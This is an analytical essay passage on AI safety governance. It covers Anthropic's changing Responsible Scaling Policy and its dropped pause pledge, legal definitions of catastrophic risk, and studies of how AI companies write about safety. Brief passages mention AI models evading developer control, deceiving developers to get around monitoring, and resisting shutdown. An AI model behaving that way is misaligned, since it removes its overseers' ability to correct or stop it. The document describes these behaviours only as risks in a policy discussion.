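The pledge weakened in smaller ways before Anthropic removed it. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic disclosed these lapses and judged, believably, that they had made very little difference to safety. But in version 2 of the policy, it also extended the testing interval to six months and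 dropped the fixed margin.

Some of the changes in version 2 were improvements. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. It also now had to make the case that a model was far from dangerous, whereas before it only had to run a list of tests chosen in advance.

Later revisions are harder to defend. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one, a promise Christiano had singled out for praise. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities did not fall naturally into levels. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, and later that month it activated ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level did not depend much on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may well be true,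 but Anthropic could rewrite the standard days before having to meet it, so it was not under much outside control.

### Why Anthropic removed the pledge

Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the work on version 3. Anthropic (2026) began its explanation of the new policy with what had worked. To meet ASL-3, the company had built increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block material about chemical and biological weapons. It said that these safeguards had been feasible at a reasonable cost, that competitors had adopted similar policies, and that governments had started to require such policies.

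Other parts of the plan had failed. Anthropic had expected that reaching its thresholds would persuade competitors and governments to act. But its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but its uncertainty about the risk was a poor argument for asking an entire industry to stop.

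Governments had also come to care more about competitiveness and growth, and the American federal government had done little about safety. The upper levels of the old policy looked impossible for one company to reach. RAND, an American research organisation, grades security by the attackers it can stop, and describes its highest level, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

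Anthropic's central argument, in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe as a result. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

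Anthropic withdrew the pledge before keeping it had done the company anything like the harm it feared. OpenAI's promise to stand aside for a safer rival ended in much the same way, but Anthropic explained its decision at length, and its pledge had already led to some real work on safeguards.

### The case for and against version 3

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, viewed the update rather negatively at first but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and offer something else in return. They prefer the third option because they think it is better to be honest than to keep a commitment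 the company would not follow.

That argument depends on Anthropic being unwilling to pause. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, so they lost little when the pledge was removed, but someone who had believed it lost much more. Williams and Freund acknowledge that many people took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. They also acknowledge that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending the model's release will not get the same reaction.

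The new Risk Reports are the best part of the change. In them, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve the report. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that explains its decisions in such a structured way. But they compare the arrangement to Anthropic grading its own homework, because the company still chooses its goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

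They also think that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as committing a minimum number of staff to its safety goals. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They worry that other companies will follow Anthropic's retreat but won't produce similar reports.

Critics outside the company were less forgiving, and the organisers of a November 2026 statement against Anthropic cited the pledge's removal. Campos's criticism of the "white knight clause" looks perceptive in retrospect. The exception began as an emergency measure in a footnote and became a rule about ordinary competitors in version 2. By version 3, the whole policy was based on its logic.

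Under version 3, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two cases. The first is if it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is if all the competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. Both cases depend on facts about competitors that Anthropic admits it often won't be able to establish.

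### What happened at the threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company can. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, a modest transfer of control away from management. Version 3.3 mainly adjusted the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4 Anthropic agreed to disclose every redaction in its public reports, but it stopped promising a completely unredacted copy to all staff with ordinary clearance. At least 200 employees now get one. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December.

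The most important revisions concerned AI that speeds up AI research. One way for Anthropic to reach its threshold for this capability is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. Anthropic defines this as making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a developer that gained 81-fold in a single year would have doubled the rate of progress.

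In version 3.4, Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company said it wanted to identify the start of a runaway process, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, but had found this difficult to define.

METR, formerly ARC Evals, checked Anthropic's assessment of this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic's report had denied. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers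 at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a document for its stock market flotation that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

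This is the closest comparison available between the old policy and the new one, though it is imperfect because Anthropic had reworded the threshold and the old policy was based on what individual models could do. Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of this kind would have required at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels. If it lacked either, the company would have had to stop or use its exception. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically and report on the results. A strong argument that nobody could steal the weights is only a recommendation to the industry.

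The new policy may have made Anthropic more candid by reducing the consequences of admitting that it had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund note that under the old policy, the company had a reason not to admit this, because doing so could force it to stop. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3 appeared, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out one of the old research thresholds. In November, it declared the new threshold met on the basis of a forecast.

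The nonbinding goals did lead to some work. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it aimed to become better at finding ways around its own biological weapons filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It was only moderately confident of doing this by January 2027, and it finished in October 2026. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but the work seems to have been more than a formality.

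### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces the passage in which Amodei said the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

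*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the resulting delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the delay. Anthropic had postponed one training run but continued its other research. If the company kept up the 14-day wait throughout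 the period of fastest progress, the group expected the full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later.

The two figures are compatible because Amodei was describing a sacrifice in a commercial race, while Lifland was estimating how much time the world would gain. A company can lose weeks of its lead over competitors and barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei's measure is more relevant to whether "responsible scaling" obliged Anthropic to sacrifice anything. By that measure the delay counts in Anthropic's favour, especially as the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

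Yet the RSP did not require the delay. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", and added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Amodei hopes competitors will copy Anthropic's good practices, in what the company calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and encourages others to do both. Mowshowitz considers this a bad bargain because, in his view, even Anthropic's precautions are badly inadequate.

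ARC Evals had wanted developers to commit in advance, so that an outsider could tell from a test result that a company had to stop. Anthropic never announced a pause under that kind of commitment. Its first publicly announced delay of a training run on safety grounds came after it had dropped the commitment, and Anthropic decided for itself when to begin the delay, how much safer the next model had to be, and when to resume training.

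## "Catastrophic risk": from human extinction to damage thresholds

Anthropic's pledge to pause covered only catastrophic risks, so its scope depended on what counted as a catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. By the end of that year Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks about "catastrophic risk" rather than extinction. The laws of California and New York now use the same phrase.

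A catastrophic risk threatens very large harm but, unlike an existential risk, need not threaten extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity could probably recover from a pandemic that killed a hundred million people, for example, but it would still be a catastrophe. Every existential risk is also catastrophic, so a movement that switches to the broader term can in principle keep all its original concerns. The practical effect of the switch depends largely on how much harm the definition requires and which kinds of disaster it includes.

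### Why "catastrophic" became the usual word

Talk of extinction by AI was easy to mock. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to critics of the idea, describes two attacks from 2023. An editorial in Nature told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. A week later, a Washington Post article called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

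The term "catastrophic" met less resistance than "extinction", sometimes from the same people. Britain's House of Lords thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But it also thought catastrophic risks, though less likely than cyberattacks or disinformation, could not be ruled out.

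Advocates had another reason to look for other words. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and don't see how stories of extinction relate to their own lives. Concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. This explains why a campaigner might drop "existential", but it doesn't explain well why one would choose "catastrophic", because the harms that moved people were much closer to everyday life than a catastrophe is.

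The needs of policy better explain the choice of "catastrophic risk" over "extinction". A developer can test whether its model helps a novice make a known pathogen, but it has no test for whether the model will end humanity. Legislators need a threshold that a court can apply, and they can define a catastrophe by a set amount of damage. The broader term also makes it easier to build a coalition, since people who think extinction is far-fetched may still want to prevent a biological attack. Companies may also have had a commercial reason to avoid the word "extinction", although executives who had just signed a statement about it were evidently not very reluctant to use the word.

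### Six definitions

In its first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, OpenAI (2023) defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or kill or severely harm many people. The definition explicitly included existential risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) defines "severe harm" instead, replaces "many" people with "thousands", and no longer mentions existential risk in the definition. OpenAI said it had deliberately set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

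Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" without a numerical threshold. In a footnote to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the term refers to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. The footnote is unchanged in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

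The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) is far more specific. A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
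- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York copied this almost word for word when it amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The main addition is a clause that excludes a fall in a company's share value from loss of property.

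The European Union instead uses the term "systemic risk" and gives no figure for deaths or damage. Its AI Act defines the term as a risk that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires every company that signs it to consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation", the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

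| Document and date | Term | Amount of harm | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, draft framework, 18 December 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm to or death of many people | None. The definition includes existential risk. |
| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None in the definition, but OpenAI applies five criteria when it chooses which dangers to track. |
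| *Code of Practice for GPAI*, July 2025 | Systemic risk | No number. The impact on the EU market must be significant. | The risk must be specific to the most advanced models and able to spread at scale. |
| SB 53, 29 September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses of over $1 billion | A single incident, involving one of three kinds of model behaviour |
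| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4, February to July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No number. Examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. | None |
| RAISE Act, as amended on 27 March 2026 | Catastrophic risk | As in SB 53, except that lost share value does not count | As in SB 53 |

The European code tells companies to look beyond the four named dangers for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, and harm to the environment and animals. A company could decide that none of these meets the legal definition of systemic risk, but it has to consider them first. Michelle Lopes Maldonado's article *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, which compares several of these laws, is therefore not quite right that the code narrows systemic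 risk to the four dangers.

### Four cases

These definitions are about risks, so they apply before anything has gone wrong. For each disaster below, the table shows whether a developer that foresaw it would have to treat it as catastrophic, severe or systemic.

| Case | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | EU code | SB 53 and RAISE | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack causes $2 billion of damage and no deaths | No | No | Probably | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control | Almost certainly not |
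| A poisoning kills 60 people | Unclear | No | Probably | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon | Almost certainly not |
| People slowly lose control of AI, with no single incident | Yes, if enough harm follows | Possibly | Yes | No | Probably |
| Humanity dies out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a single incident of a listed kind causes it | Yes |

A cyberattack that caused two billion dollars in damage would be at twice the threshold in state law but only a tiny fraction of OpenAI's. State law still would not count the attack if criminals used a model to write the malicious code and then ran the attack themselves, because the model would not have acted without human oversight. The exception would be if the model had also evaded somebody's control. The European code covers the risk of enabling large, sophisticated attacks, whether a person or a model directs them.

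The type of loss matters too. Both states count losses of intangible property, so a company's loss of valuable data should qualify. But if most of the $2 billion were a fall in share prices, New York would not count that part.

Suppose someone with no training in chemistry gets a model's help to make a nerve agent and kills 60 people in a railway station. OpenAI's 2023 draft might cover this, since 60 is arguably "many", but the 2025 version plainly doesn't. California's and New York's laws cover it, unless much the same instructions were already publicly available elsewhere.

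If a chatbot told foragers that a deadly mushroom was safe to eat, and 60 of them died in separate households over a year, the state laws would not treat the deaths as a catastrophe, because they would involve no weapon and no single incident. The drafters probably wanted this result. Hundreds of millions of people use these products, and without such a condition, a long series of unrelated accidents would together count as a catastrophe.

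People could lose control of AI gradually, without anyone dying, if companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems until nobody can take them back. The European code covers this directly because it treats the loss of people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model as the danger itself. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI systems that could, through sabotage, permanently and greatly raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. That threshold doesn't require anyone to be hurt at the time, but it does require sabotage, which a gradual handover might not involve.

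The state laws deal worst with a gradual handover of control to AI. California's legislature named loss of control among its reasons for passing SB 53, and the law's list of behaviours includes "evading the control" of a developer or user. But the behaviour counts only if a single incident could pass the threshold for deaths or damage. The law's separate definition of a "critical safety incident" partly fills the gap. It includes a loss of control that injures just one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is injured, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But a handover that everyone agreed to, one step at a time, might never produce an event that somebody could report on a particular date.

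OpenAI's 2025 framework falls somewhere in the middle. The company tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, not already possible with older tools, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow loss of control could pass the last test because it might be impossible to undo, but it would less easily count as measurable. In the same revision, OpenAI moved the ability to act independently for long periods, and to replicate and resist shutdown, from its main list to a list of research subjects. It judged that its account of how these abilities would cause harm was not mature enough. It kept AI self-improvement on the main list, partly because a sudden acceleration could leave people unable to keep control.

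Extinction is large enough to meet every definition of catastrophic risk. An engineered plague would easily qualify under SB 53. It is less clear that the law would cover extinction after a long decline in human influence, since that might not result from a single incident. SB 53 also excludes any risk from lawful activity by the federal government. If the American armed forces lawfully used a model in a way that might start a nuclear war, that risk would not count as catastrophic under the law, however many people could die.

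### Lower numbers and narrower lists

Casualty thresholds fell in both California and New York legislation, whereas someone who thinks that companies softened the movement's language might expect them to have risen, so that only enormous disasters count. An early analysis of California's SB 53 by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the threshold as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the Committee's later analysis gives it as more than 50. In New York, the original RAISE Act's "critical harms" began at 100 people or $1 billion of damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the amended threshold as more than 50 people or more than $1 billion.

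SB 53 sets its threshold for financial damage at $1 billion, double the $500 million in the vetoed SB 1047. That is still at least a hundred times lower than OpenAI's threshold, and SB 53's casualty threshold is dozens of times lower than OpenAI's.

A lower threshold does not make a law stricter overall. New York's amendments reduced the casualty threshold, so more events now count as catastrophes, but they also narrowed the group of developers the law covers, cut the penalties and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

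Anthropic's policy contains a smaller example of this. In version 3.0, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerned damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By version 3.4, the damage only had to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which covers more weapons. But the capability required of the model also changed, from significantly helping a moderately resourced team with expert support to replacing one of the world's few leading specialists. Replacing a specialist is probably harder, so Anthropic seems to have raised the capability requirement, even though it lowered the damage requirement.

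Critics who say the definitions were "softened" therefore need to say which part became weaker. State law sets a much lower damage threshold than the companies' own policies, and it covers events far smaller than the extinction that the movement first worried about, but it covers fewer kinds of disaster. These definitions do much more for people who mainly fear an engineered pandemic than for people who fear that humanity will gradually lose its influence, because the state laws recognise only disasters that happen in a single incident.

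A low threshold may also weaken the word "catastrophic", through the kind of concept creep that Haslam described. The word now covers both 51 serious injuries and human extinction. OpenAI's stated reason for its high threshold suggests the same worry, that smaller disasters might take attention from the worst ones. A company with a low threshold must still prepare for a plague as well as a poisoning, since both exceed it. But it may spend most of its effort on whichever is easier to handle, and a definition alone cannot prevent that.

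Companies can also narrow a policy by shortening the list of dangers it covers. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release. Three months later, the European code included harmful manipulation among its four named risks.

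### Two definitions in one company

As a result, OpenAI now uses two definitions of catastrophic risk. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the new laws, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* again includes harmful manipulation among the risks, and its threshold is California's $1 billion in damage or "greater than 50 fatalities". California also counts serious injuries, so the wording is narrower than the law, though OpenAI presents it as an example of what the definition includes. OpenAI adds that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

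Anthropic similarly uses its own meaning of "catastrophic" in the RSP and legal definitions elsewhere. This is partly sensible, because a company that thinks about extinction should not have to stop using the word when a legislature gives it a lower threshold. But it also means that the companies still control what the word means in their own policies. OpenAI still uses its older framework. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company used it in August to conclude that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

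The law has led OpenAI to address some dangers again, though only to a limited extent so far. Without the European code, OpenAI might not have covered manipulation in a safety framework at all. The company describes its approach to harmful manipulation as "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release will usually work better than testing beforehand. It also describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory.

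California's definition is harder for a company to change. SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year from 2027, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". The $1 billion threshold is not tied to inflation, so it will gradually cover smaller losses in real terms unless legislators raise it.

The law has a second, slightly broader definition of catastrophic risk in its protections for employees who report dangers. The main definition refers only to frontier models, while California's *Labor Code section 1107* refers to any "foundation model" that a frontier developer makes. An employee of a large developer could therefore report a catastrophic risk from a model too small for the rest of the law to cover.

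### The argument that catastrophe distracts

Other critics object to any focus on catastrophe, whatever the threshold. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in the *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into its taskforce. Lazar and Nelson thought the field's technical agenda was inadequate, and that only an approach that also studied society could limit the dangers of advanced AI, both present and future.

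Brian Chen, of the research institute Data & Society, worried that even a broad definition would not solve the problem. Kamala Harris, speaking in London during the Bletchley Park summit, asked governments to address threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023) observed in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that many people applauded her mention of current harms, but that she still organised policy around "safe AI".

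A related complaint is about who decides which danger matters most. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some attention, but argues that wealthy countries treat them as the most important while remaining ignorant of suffering elsewhere. Its example is Kenya, where misinformation was doing damage before large language models existed.

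Lowering the threshold would not address these critics' objection. If California reduced its figure from 50 people to five, the definition would still not cover software that rejects job applicants because of their race, since this isn't one of the three listed behaviours. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise notes that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risk rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy.

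### What happens when people read about doomsday

The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms is partly a claim about psychology, so researchers can test it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

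Headlines about catastrophe did not make study participants less worried about problems such as bias, although the critics' view of the public implies that they should have. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the participants, who lived in the United States and Britain, were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Warnings about existential threats increased fear of such threats, but those who read the warnings remained more worried about biased decisions and lost jobs. Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present problems.

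This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that frightening stories make people worry less about ordinary problems. The sample was large, and all three experiments tested the idea directly. They have limits even as studies of the public, because reading a few headlines in a survey is different from seeing years of news coverage, and people in other countries might respond differently.

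The experiments can't show much about legislators or companies. A survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, but legislatures have limited time and companies have a limited number of engineers. If a company moved ten people from moderating hate speech to testing models for knowledge of biological weapons, it could do less about hate speech while the public stayed just as worried about it. Lazar and Nelson's complaint was mostly about that kind of choice. But their example doesn't prove that one decision caused the other, because companies may have cut their trust and safety teams simply to save money.

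A better test would compare budgets, staff and legislative time before and after catastrophe became a popular subject. California offers mixed evidence. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on AI policy. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned that powerful AI could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms". They left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres because they understood the governor's request to be mainly about frontier models. People worried about those subjects had reason to feel overlooked.

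But American states kept making rules about present harms. Maldonado cites a Colorado law and Californian rules on automated decisions, and changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act. These deal with problems such as discrimination and the misuse of data, and they apply to how people use an AI system rather than how a developer builds it. Maldonado thinks the two kinds of law should stay separate but refer to each other where appropriate. States regulated both kinds of harm in the same few years, though nobody knows whether they would have done more about discrimination if catastrophic risk had never come up.

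## How companies write about safety in their own documents

People who draft laws and safety frameworks choose their words carefully, because someone may later hold a company to them. Developers also publish many looser documents, such as blog posts, help pages and mission statements, in which they rarely define their terms. These are good evidence of how quickly a company adopted the movement's words and which readers it used them with, but much weaker evidence of why it adopted them or what its staff then did.

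### Ten years of OpenAI's website

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 454 documents that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Of these, 424 were articles from the News and Research sections of its website and 30 were research publications, some with outside co-authors. The researchers sorted related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" counted as one, and calculated how often each concept came up every year. These are some of their figures for the web articles:

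| Year | Safe, safety, safely | Risk | Alignment | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 5 | 2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 57 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 37 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 40 | 7 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 18 | 3 |

OpenAI used "safe" and its variants more than ten times as often in 2024 as in 2022. Only 16 of the 424 articles contained any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The word appeared most often in the announcement that OpenAI had hired Scott Schools as chief compliance officer, where it appeared only because Schools had been "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer" at Uber.

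These are raw counts, so they rise when OpenAI publishes more, whatever it writes about. The last row covers only about seven months. At the same pace, "safe" would have reached roughly 550 by the end of 2025, still below the 2024 figure.

Names containing the word "safety" also inflate its count. In 2019 OpenAI wrote about Safety Gym, its set of benchmarks for training systems safely, and in 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee. The count for "policy" is even more clearly misleading. The word appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly because it is the reinforcement learning term for the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

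The count for "safe" in 2015 is zero, although the launch-day copy of OpenAI's first statement contains "safely". Wilfley and colleagues presumably counted the website version, which leaves the word out, so their figures describe OpenAI's archive as it stood in 2025, which may differ from what the company first published. The "ethics" column adds up to 16, the same as the number of articles, even though five of those articles used the word more than once. It may count articles rather than uses, or leave out forms such as "ethical".

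Comparing two words within the same year controls for how much OpenAI published. In 2022 OpenAI used "alignment" almost as often as "safe", but by 2024 it used "safe" 17 times as often. A few long posts could account for the high figure for "alignment" in 2022, but the word never returned to that level, while use of "safe" grew tenfold. OpenAI therefore came to use the movement's broadest word on its website much more than the most specialised one.

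Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into talk of safety and alignment, and that this was "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to protect a reputation. The first claim goes a little beyond their figures, because OpenAI's website hardly mentioned ethics in any year, so there was not much for "safety" to absorb. The second needs a comparison between what OpenAI wrote and what it did, which they leave to future research.

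Their finding about how OpenAI wrote for different readers is more convincing. They checked 180 of OpenAI's research publications and found some form of "ethics" in 17% of them, compared with 4% of the web articles. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside the company. OpenAI seems to have used the word more with academics than with the public. It also used "ethics" as a label for articles that didn't use the word. Of 52 research articles filed under "Ethics & Safety", only seven contained "ethics" in the text.

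### Which harms the documents cover

Word counts show that OpenAI began using "safe" and "risk" on a large scale in 2023, but not what it meant by them. When Wilfley and colleagues grouped phrases by meaning, they found that security, governance and transparency overlapped heavily with safety on OpenAI's website, but less so in its research publications. The overlap on the website fits the broad sense of "safety" that had become common by then.

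*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) examines which harms developers write about, using a keyword search on about a dozen topics. The search covered technical reports from 2022 to 2025 for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and China's Qwen and DeepSeek. Developers had considered discrimination, hate speech, and violent, sexual or illegal content from the beginning. They paid more attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the last two years. They had written very little about addiction to chatbots or about "deskilling", in which people lose abilities they no longer practise.

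Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, though they admit these rest heavily on their own perception. Offensive text is fairly easy to detect, and removing it makes customers more comfortable. Deskilling develops slowly over many conversations, and the obvious remedy is to encourage people to use the product less. A company has no commercial reason to do that.

The survey results show that developers widened "safety" selectively, since dependence on chatbots worried the public but was not prominent in company documents. The survey didn't cover loss of control, the danger that the movement originally cared about, so it can't show whether these everyday harms displaced it. A keyword search also counts a topic as covered if a developer merely discusses it.

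### Responsibility without accountability

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read fewer documents much more closely. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because their chatbots are widely used. They searched each company's website for pages containing any of the words harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability or mitigation. They collected the top 25 results for each company, leaving out duplicates, irrelevant marketing and anything by outside authors. The resulting 75 documents were 38 news updates, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages.

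De and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, which treats language as a way of exercising power. Analysts using this method look for what a text makes seem natural and what it leaves out. De and colleagues labelled passages first by subject and then by rhetorical technique, and arrived at six findings.

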